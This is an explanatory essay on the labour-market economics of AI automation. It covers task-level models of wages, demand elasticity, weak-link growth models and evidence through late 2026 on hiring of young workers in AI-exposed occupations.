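Two jobs can lose the same number of tasks to machines, yet pay can rise in one and fall in the other. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the harder problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking.

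| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

According to Autor and Thompson, the effect depends on who can do the remaining work. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, less skilled people can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the simple tasks, fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls.

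They tested this on 303 American occupations. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description were, assuming that a word like "reconciling" signals more training than "lifting". In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment to rise relative to other occupations. The opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost simple tasks. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk did more work and firms needed only so much bookkeeping, a possibility their model excludes by assumption.

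The result suggests that AI could lower the pay of some well-paid professionals. Earlier office software mostly took over work that followed fixed rules, but AI can now take over judgments that need years of training. If reading scans is the most expert part of a radiologist's job and AI takes it over, the remaining work could be easier to learn and worth less. The law might still reserve that work for doctors, but their pay would then depend on the legal restriction rather than on scarce skill.

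People in the same job can also fare very differently. Suppose two lawyers each earn $50 an hour and spend 40% of their time on documents and 60% with clients. The first is better at documents than with clients, and the reverse is true of the second. The model in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) calculates pay from a worker's skill at each task, weighted by the time spent on it. With one plausible set of skills, automating the document work cuts the first lawyer's pay to $41 an hour and raises the second's to $67, before any change in fees.

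To estimate such effects for the whole American economy, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task. They inferred workers' skills from the occupations people chose and the wages they earned in a long-running survey. They assumed that language models automate part of each kind of task, in proportion to that kind's exposure to AI.

Wages rise on average for people in moderately exposed occupations, who spend more time on what they do best, and fall for those in highly exposed ones, where AI takes over that work. People who stay in highly exposed occupations see both the largest gains and the largest losses. Some of those who lose stay because the other jobs they could do rely on the same devalued skills. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

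These are projections of a hypothetical change, not measured effects of AI. They also depend on how much AI can automate, as scored in a 2024 study. More capable AI would move occupations from the moderate group into the high one. In the 2025 version of Freund and Mann's paper, only 2% of occupations had a single task that took up more than half of the working time, so automating one kind of task rarely eliminates a job, though automating a dozen might.

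### Does higher output per worker mean more jobs?

The gains in the O-ring example assume that the product's price stays the same. If everyone in an occupation produces more, the price falls, and the effect on workers depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose output per worker rises 4.6-fold and the elasticity is 0.5. Customers would buy all the extra output only if the price fell to about a twenty-first of its old level. Each worker would then bring in 78% less money, so many would have to leave the occupation.

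Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans asks when such automation makes a job better and when it just leaves fewer people doing it. Suppose AI that costs almost nothing lets each of 100 lawyers serve ten times as many clients, and competition cuts fees to a tenth of what they were.

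| Elasticity of demand | Legal work that clients buy | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32 |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 100 |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 316 |

The occupation grows if the elasticity is above 1, as cotton weaving did when yarn became cheap, and shrinks if it is below 1, as farming did because people can eat only so much. The elasticity can also change over time. Cheaper lawyers would attract many people who now go without one, but once everyone with a legal problem has a lawyer, further price cuts would bring in few new clients.

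Radiologists have benefited from rising demand so far. Their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make scans cheaper and faster to produce. But the American population was also ageing and more people had health insurance, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower costs. A shortage of radiologists also affects why hospitals buy AI. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), hospitals are buying it to read more scans, not to replace radiologists. They might choose differently if they had enough radiologists.

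### Why exposure scores do not predict job losses

Many forecasts of job losses start from AI exposure, a measure of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. In the best-known estimate, which Imas recounts, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes. About 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. These figures measure what the technology could speed up, but readers often take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of a job will disappear.

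An exposure score can't show whether the exposed tasks are the expert ones, whether the employer can separate them from the rest, how many more customers a lower price would attract, or whether automation is worth its cost to the firm. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because adding up exposed tasks one by one misses the extra time a worker can give to the others.

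The effect on workers also depends on how exposure to AI is spread across their tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured workers' exposure from 2010 to 2023. In their framework, demand for labour falls as average exposure rises. For a given average, though, demand is higher when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. An accountant whose software does all the data entry and nothing else may be better off than one whose software does a third of every task.

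AI can also affect occupations with low scores, because displaced workers may move into them. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* describes projections in which the share of people working as scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while the share in mechanical and transport jobs rises by almost 1.5%. If changing occupations were harder, pay would differ more between them.

### When AI can run the whole workflow

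All these reasons for optimism depend on the worker still having something to do, so they weaken as AI takes on longer stretches of work. The multiplication in the O-ring model applies to machines as well as people. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so somebody has to check almost everything. At 99% a step, it gets all ten right 90% of the time, and one check at the end may be enough. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore remove most of the human work at once.

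*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* describes how AI can take over a step that a person does better if AI already handles the steps before and after it. The same logic threatens strong bundles, jobs whose tasks are hard to separate. Knowing the context that the tasks share protects a worker when the AI sees only one task, but an AI that reads all the files, attends the meetings and writes the report has that context too. OpenAI's agents already finish many research tasks of a few hours without human help, so people can now hand over some whole pieces of work.

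Liability is likely to last longer, because it depends on law rather than on what AI can do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, but they don't require the physician to spend a particular amount of time on it. If a radiologist now needs ten minutes for a scan and would need one minute to approve a reliable AI report, hospitals would need ten times as many scans to keep every radiologist equally busy with reading. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new "AI-native" practices already claim to make radiologists more efficient.

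Gans treats radiologists as an early warning for other workers, and argues that their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. Their survival is reasonable evidence about AI that can do a third of a job, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do all of it, which no hospital had before 2026. Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, but he makes the same exception for AGI.

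The people who keep their jobs may still do very well. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that, near full automation, total labour income can collapse while average pay in the few remaining human jobs holds up or rises. If an occupation shrinks from 1,000 people on $80,000 to ten people on $200,000, average pay rises by 150% but the total wage bill falls from $80 million to $2 million. The other 990 people need work elsewhere, and their pay will depend on how much of the economy still has tasks that only people can do.

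## Can the work AI does not do hold up wages across the whole economy?

When a machine takes over part of a job, the tasks it can't do often become more valuable. The same could happen across a whole economy. If AI supplied legal advice and software at almost no cost, nurses and electricians might earn more, because customers would have more money to spend on work that machines couldn't do. Whether most people would gain depends on the demand for the remaining work and how many people compete to do it.

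### Why plentiful computers earn so little

Suppose a bicycle needs a frame and two wheels, and machines start making wheels for free. The whole price of a bicycle would then go to the frame makers, and an extra wheel would be worthless without an extra frame. Frames and wheels are an extreme case of complements, but whenever one input can't easily replace another, income flows to whichever is scarce.

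Computers have followed this pattern so far. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of American business output going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, because the price of computing power fell faster than its use grew.

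AI may already be an exception to the pattern. In an interview with Alex Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made the chip useful for more valuable work. If people keep finding such uses, owners of compute could receive a growing share of income. Imas called the number of new uses "the ultimate question".

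### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol explained how workers whose productivity never rises can still get pay rises. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians about as long as it did in 1800. Musicians' pay has risen many times over since then because they could otherwise have left for factories and offices, where rising productivity was pushing up wages. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

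Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour and a barber gives two haircuts, and both earn $20 an hour. Ignoring other costs, a shirt costs $2 and a haircut $10. If better machines let the factory worker make 30 shirts an hour and factory pay rises to $60 an hour, barbers will leave the trade unless they earn $60 too. A haircut then costs $30 and a shirt still costs $2. Customers who buy as many haircuts as before spend more of their income on them.

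This mechanism works only if the factory keeps hiring. If machines made shirts without workers, no factory job would draw barbers away, and former shirt makers would be looking for work as barbers. Haircuts could still become more expensive, but only if customers had more money and bid against one another for a limited number of barbers. So Baumol's account of the past two centuries can't by itself show that wages would rise after AI had replaced office workers.

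### How much richer would free office work make a country?

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the gain when machines become infinitely good at some tasks and the other tasks stay as they were. Suppose the economy has several groups of tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Output is then given by

output^((σ−1)/σ) = a sum with one term for each group of tasks

Each term is a constant times the amount of that work done, raised to the same power, (σ−1)/σ. In a competitive economy, a group's share of income equals its share of the sum. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a group's term shrinks towards zero as the amount of that work grows without limit. If the group earned a share s of income beforehand, the sum falls to 1−s of its old value. Undoing the power gives

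new output ÷ old output = (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so making a share s of the economy free and unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1−s). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income, which is half of what workers receive. Making all cognitive work free would raise output by 50%.

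| Income share of the tasks that become free | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Economists also call bottleneck tasks weak links. The last column shows how much the result depends on σ. When σ is 1 or above, there are no weak links, and output would become infinite if even one task were free.

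Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3, which gives the 19% gain in the table. The Conversable Economist post *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) uses that 19% to argue that AI's effect on growth will be modest. But American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and a 19% gain over ten years would nearly double that rate.

### Who would receive the gain?

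The formula gives total output, not pay. To see how pay might change, suppose a simple economy has as many office workers as manual workers, σ is 0.5, and office workers, manual workers and the owners of equipment each receive a third of income. AI then does all the office work at no cost, and there are no robots.

| | Output | Pay of a manual worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 |
| AI does all office work and nobody changes jobs | 1.5 | 2.25 |
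| All the office workers move into manual work | 2 | 1 |
| Investors add equipment until it earns its old return | 4 | 4 |

At first, manual workers earn far more and office workers earn nothing. When the office workers retrain as builders and cleaners, the number of manual workers doubles and their pay falls back to its original level, although the country is twice as rich. Wages rise again only when investors have built enough equipment for everybody. If σ is 0.3, crowding cuts pay to 37% of its old level, and pay recovers to 2.7 times that level once the equipment arrives.

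The example optimistically assumes that a former accountant is as good at plumbing as a plumber. It also assumes that people have time to build four times as much equipment before machines can do manual work. If cheap robots arrive while pay is at the level in the third row, it may never reach the level in the fourth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument in more detail. It is a working paper published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive occupations is then 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. Output is 32% higher, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

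Manual workers do so well in this scenario because few office workers have moved into manual jobs by 2030. The economists assume that people change occupations slowly and that wages adjust slowly. In the long run, everyone in their model earns the same wage, usually a higher one than without AI, because investors can always build more equipment. Owners of capital gain most in the meantime. The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason the economists stop at 2030. They don't estimate how likely this scenario is, and in their modest scenario AI raises output by only 1.6%.

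### What past automation did for wages

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from automation. When a firm replaces a person with a machine, the two usually cost about the same at that moment, so the switch adds almost nothing to output. The gain comes later, because the machine improves at the task faster than the person would have. They estimate that, in American business between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

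They then imagine that firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, would have disappeared. Machines would have become so plentiful relative to human work that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%.

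Workers would therefore have received nearly all the income in this hypothetical America. But by Jones and Tonetti's figures, the same workers and equipment would have produced less than half as much in 2023, so wages would have been roughly a sixth below their actual level. Workers can receive a larger share of income when the tasks they do are scarce, yet still be poorer because too many tasks are done slowly.

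The estimates depend on a shaky measure of automation. The two economists asked a ChatGPT research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". On this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear.

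### How slowly might the weak links disappear?

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to simulate the future. In slides from May 2026, Jones presents two scenarios with newer figures than their March paper. If AI continues the historical pace of automation, income per person is about 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above in 2060. If machines throughout the economy start improving as fast as computers have, growth reaches about 7% a year around 2030 and 13% by 2040.

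What happens to workers in the very long run depends on the last few tasks:

- If machines eventually do everything, capital receives all the income and growth explodes.
- If people must always do 3% of tasks, capital's share falls to zero and workers receive everything. Growth then slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to get better at those tasks.
- If machines keep taking over tasks but never quite finish, capital's share settles at a little over a third.

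At the historical pace, these three futures look the same for about 75 years. We therefore could not infer much from rising wages in 2050 about whether workers would eventually receive all of the income or none of it.

Critics think the model automates the remaining tasks too slowly. The blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as helping a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to arrive around 2030, allowing AI to beat people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on. After that, a shortage of energy might still limit growth, but it would not hold up wages.

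*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a different objection to the model, which assumes that each new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Inventors can make the most money by automating whichever task is holding back the rest, so firms would aim their research at the weak links. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a separate input, which investors could multiply as they multiply machines. Coey also doubts that data from the past 40 years or more can show how ideas will grow once AI helps to produce them, but admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

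The critics have a good case on cognitive tasks, because the data behind the estimates end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do hours of research or programming on their own. Their case is weaker for physical work, since robots still lagged well behind in late 2026. If the critics are right about robots too, growth will be faster than Jones and Tonetti expect, and wages will lose this support sooner.

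### A bottleneck in software

Programming is a good place to look for weak links because AI does so much of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

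| Measure of activity | Increase after adopting all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 16-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The increase shrinks at every step towards a finished product. AI wrote the code, but people still had to review it, combine it with other people's work and decide when it was ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage, close to the value Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy.

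They also counted new apps in four online stores. The number rose, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all in one of the others, but people didn't use new apps any more than before. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor or users were slow to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

This matters for wages because a step that only people can do raises their pay only if customers want more of what it helps produce. If customers have no use for more apps, a firm has little reason to bid up the pay of the people who review them. The study measured output, not pay, so it can't settle how wages respond. It also left out software that companies write for their own use, and matching may not account for all the relevant differences between developers who choose to adopt AI and those who don't.

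The bottleneck may not last either. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the results reflect ways of working from before AI. He suggested using smaller teams and putting more people on the late stages, where projects get stuck. Better AI might also review code well enough that people don't need to check it. The bottleneck would then move to another task, which might not be one that people do.

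### Have capital and labour been complements?

*The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combines 2,419 estimates of that elasticity from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates vary widely, mostly because the studies use different assumptions about how technology changes over time, but together they point to a value below 1.

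Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9. They argue that this is too high, partly because journals prefer to publish some results over others. After they corrected for this and for two methodological problems, the average fell to 0.3. Jones and Tonetti think the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because when machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for the same tasks and also give them new tasks, and the usual estimates include both responses.

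An elasticity as low as 0.3 describes an economy in which most machines need people. Trammell pointed out to Patel that nothing has yet been fully automated if you count the whole supply chain. About half of what Americans spend on computers and electronics goes to wages, including those of the people who make the parts and the factory equipment.

Full automation would change the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, because the elasticity reflects which tasks machines can do. In the models above, a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, and capital and labour look like complements only because some tasks still need a person. Once no such tasks are left, the elasticity becomes infinite, and a machine that was even slightly cheaper than a worker could replace the worker entirely. The thousands of existing estimates come from an economy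 where some tasks need people. They are therefore good evidence about wages while that remains true, but they can't be used to predict how long it will.

### Would people pay for a human being?

Some tasks may stay human even if machines become better at them, because their value depends partly on a human doing them. This is called relational work. Imas, who works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, thinks people too often picture ballerinas when they hear the term. A better example would be a doctor whose patients would still pay more to hear their results from a person after AI had taken over the paperwork, tests and diagnosis.

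Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they bid much more if they thought a person, rather than AI, had made it. When they heard there were 500 copies, the price of the human print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI print stayed the same. Imas's explanation is that buyers had wanted a connection with one particular artist.

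If that is right, relational work is hard to scale up, which would help it employ many people. A tutor or a carer can look after only a few people at once, whereas a singer can sell a million recordings. But customers' time also limits how many people this work can employ. To employ half of all adults for 35 hours a week in one-to-one service, the average adult would have to receive 17.5 hours of it a week, or two and a half hours a day. Small children and frail old people need more than that, but most healthy adults would probably find it a nuisance. Group service employs fewer people, since teaching pupils in classes of 20 takes only a twentieth as many teachers as giving them the same hours of one-to-one teaching.

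Pay would depend on the share of income people spent on services provided by humans. Suppose, as before, that output starts at $100 per hour of work and a person needs $20 an hour to live. If everyone worked the same hours in relational jobs, machines did everything else, and there were no other costs, average pay would be as follows.

| Share of income spent on human service | Output triples | Output rises tenfold | Output rises fiftyfold |
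|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 | $10 | $50 |
| 5% | $15 | $50 | $250 |
| 20% | $60 | $200 | $1,000 |

A rich enough society could pay people well on average while spending only a twentieth of its income on human service. But famous chess players and singers would earn far more than most. Buyers would also need income from outside human service, so demand would depend on who owned the machines.

Trammell doubts that the share of spending on human service would stay large. A Mongolian centuries ago, trying to predict what people would buy once machines made everything cheap, might have expected them to get all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People instead spent it on cars, films and thousands of other things that didn't exist yet, and the share spent on singers stayed tiny. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he thinks it could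 go either way. If people quickly tire of machine-made goods and inventors come up with few new ones, human service could take most of their income.

Nobody has good data on this. Imas said economists don't know which jobs are relational, and that to find out they would have to ask customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a person. The print experiment shows some people prefer human work, but buying a picture is very different from paying for a doctor every month.

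People who prefer a human worker can also stop choosing one as the price difference grows. Patients who would pay $20 extra to see a human doctor might not pay $500. Automatic exchanges replaced the telephone operators who connected calls over about 20 years from 1920, and callers evidently did not value a human voice enough to prevent it. According to Imas, the operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay. Therapists and teachers may do better, since conversation is much of what their customers pay for. But children who grow up with AI tutors may not feel the lack of a human teacher.

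### Jobs that society reserves for people

Governments could also reserve some jobs for people by law, perhaps those of judges, police officers and members of parliament. Korinek and Suh consider such jobs in an extension of their model, in which society keeps some tasks for people even though machines could do them.

The earlier version of their model, in which each person starts with ten units of capital and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, gives an idea of how many jobs a country would need to reserve. Human work becomes scarce only when capital per worker exceeds the number of machine tasks for each human task. If people keep 5% of tasks, capital must exceed 19 units per worker, and if they keep 1%, it must exceed 99.

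| Capital per worker | Wage if people keep 5% of tasks | Wage if people keep 1% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 19 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 216 | 86 |

While capital is scarce, jobs reserved for people don't raise anybody's pay above what a machine earns, because too many people want them. A country could raise pay in these jobs by limiting entry with licences, but everyone else would still compete with machines. With abundant capital, reserving even 1% of tasks for people could support high wages for everybody.

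This result assumes that the economy can't do without the reserved tasks. Reserving such tasks also limits growth, because total output can then grow only as fast as people's output of those tasks, as in Jones and Tonetti's future in which 3% of tasks stay human forever. Protecting jobs that the economy can grow without, which Restrepo calls supplementary, would limit growth less but also support wages less. Customers may also find a way around the protection. For example, two firms with a contract dispute could agree to let an AI arbitrator settle it in an afternoon, even if the law required every judge to be human.

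## What had AI done to jobs and pay by late 2026?

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. He said this could happen in one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate was 4.0%, down from 4.1% in October (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

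The early end of the forecast was therefore wrong, but the late end could still prove right. Unemployment would have to rise by six percentage points in three and a half years to reach 10% by May 2030. That would be a severe slump, but the rate rose from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009. Amodei said only that unemployment could reach that level, and his warnings have since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. In May he was more hopeful about the tenth of a job that AI leaves to people. By June he suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

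### Why unemployment is a poor early warning

The November rate fell partly because people left the labour market. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones, and the number of people working or looking for work shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. The official rate leaves out people who aren't working or looking, but even if all million had kept looking and found nothing, unemployment would have been about 4.6% of a labour force of roughly 170 million, still far below 10%. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, thinks employers can't find people to hire because nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

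Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while inflation was 3.7%, so an hour of work bought about 0.7% less. Real pay also fell in 2021 and 2022, when prices were rising fast and hardly anybody used AI at work, so a drop of this size can happen without AI. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 workers in November.

American companies were doing little hiring and little firing. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. In such a market, one group can do badly while the unemployment rate hardly moves. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, 100 of them leave each year, and because of AI the firm needs to hire only 80 replacements. Its workforce shrinks by 2% a year without layoffs, and the people who lose out are the 20 a year it would otherwise have hired. Many of them will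 find other work. The rest will be hard to trace, because official figures group the unemployed by their last job, and a new graduate may never have had one.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

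They find no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
| In the three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

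The economists estimate that employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of their young workers left or were laid off. Anthropic publishes an index of whether people hand whole tasks to its model, Claude, or work on them with it. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work with the model, especially among experienced workers.

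The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, which draws on the same payroll records, shows that employment of the youngest software developers and customer service representatives has fallen a good deal, while employment of older ones has grown. Both occupations are highly exposed to AI. Among home health aides, whose work is barely exposed, employment has grown most for the youngest workers. About 65% of women work in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51% of men. The lab attributes most of the gap between young women's and young men's job losses to this difference in occupations.

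Base pay has barely responded to AI. In the competitive model of wages, weaker demand for young workers should reduce both their pay and their employment. But employers seldom cut starting salaries and find it easier to advertise fewer jobs, so steady pay over three and a half years is only weak evidence that it won't fall later. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which employers can cut less visibly.

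### How much of the gap is lost work?

The employment gap between exposed and other occupations can grow without anyone being out of work. Suppose 200 young people all have jobs, 100 in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten would-be programmers become care workers instead, the groups become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, which is almost as large as the one in the payroll data.

Switching of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because total employment of 22–25-year-olds in the ADP firms fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40. But even if every missing job were a real loss, it would barely show in the national figures. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the dashboard's sample in November 2022, and the growth rates above imply that a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Bringing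 employment in that group level with their peers' would raise total employment by about 0.9%.

Some young people do seem to have switched to lower-paying work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups new graduates by how exposed their college majors are to AI. The most exposed started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. So graduates as a group can earn less even though firms haven't cut pay for any particular job.

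Unemployment figures don't show how many graduates take jobs that don't use their degrees, since a finance graduate who waits tables counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the national household survey behind the official unemployment rate to examine June to August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't jump compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including recent graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, which wasn't significantly more than in other years.

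New graduates still face the hardest job market in years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. It puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026 and thinks AI may be part of the reason. Judging by this and the Census Bureau paper, the most likely harm so far is a worse first job, with far fewer people finding no job at all. These graduates may miss training they would have used later, but few of them are economically redundant.

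### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. The main rival explanations are that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, that companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and that remote work made it easier to send junior jobs abroad.

They give several reasons to doubt that these explanations are enough. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and suitability for remote work. It has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline was more than the end of a hiring boom. None of the rival explanations predicts losses mainly where people use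 AI to replace tasks and mainly among the young.

Other results weaken the case. The gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of education. This may be because graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI is especially good at what colleges teach, adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. Some of the divergence between exposed and less exposed occupations also began before ChatGPT.

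Earlier versions of the study led with an estimate that compared workers within the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. It showed a 13% relative decline in data up to July 2025. After the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates still showed a decline but varied more with the choice of method. The 19% figure is not adjusted for differences between firms, so it may include cuts at firms that were shrinking for other reasons and happened to employ many exposed workers. According to the Stanford dashboard's account of the February 2026 version, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest adjustments, and earlier declines probably had other causes.

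The sample isn't typical of the country either. It has too many manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms, too few shops and restaurants, and more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. National surveys show a smaller gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They add that government payroll records show broadly the same pattern by age and industry.

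### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported a larger estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers calculated that the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. They think companies never hired the missing workers, which matches the hiring pattern in the ADP records.

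This method is sensitive to the trend it assumes. White-collar employment would end up 1.5 million short of the trend if it had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019, and population ageing or slower immigration could explain some of that slowdown. But white-collar employment has also fallen, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

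The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible causes, and the timing of the early decline supports them. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and few companies had reorganised work around it, whereas interest rates had been rising for a year. AI could have contributed much more since then, but the estimate doesn't separate the two periods, so AI's share of the 1.5 million could be anywhere from a small fraction to most of it.

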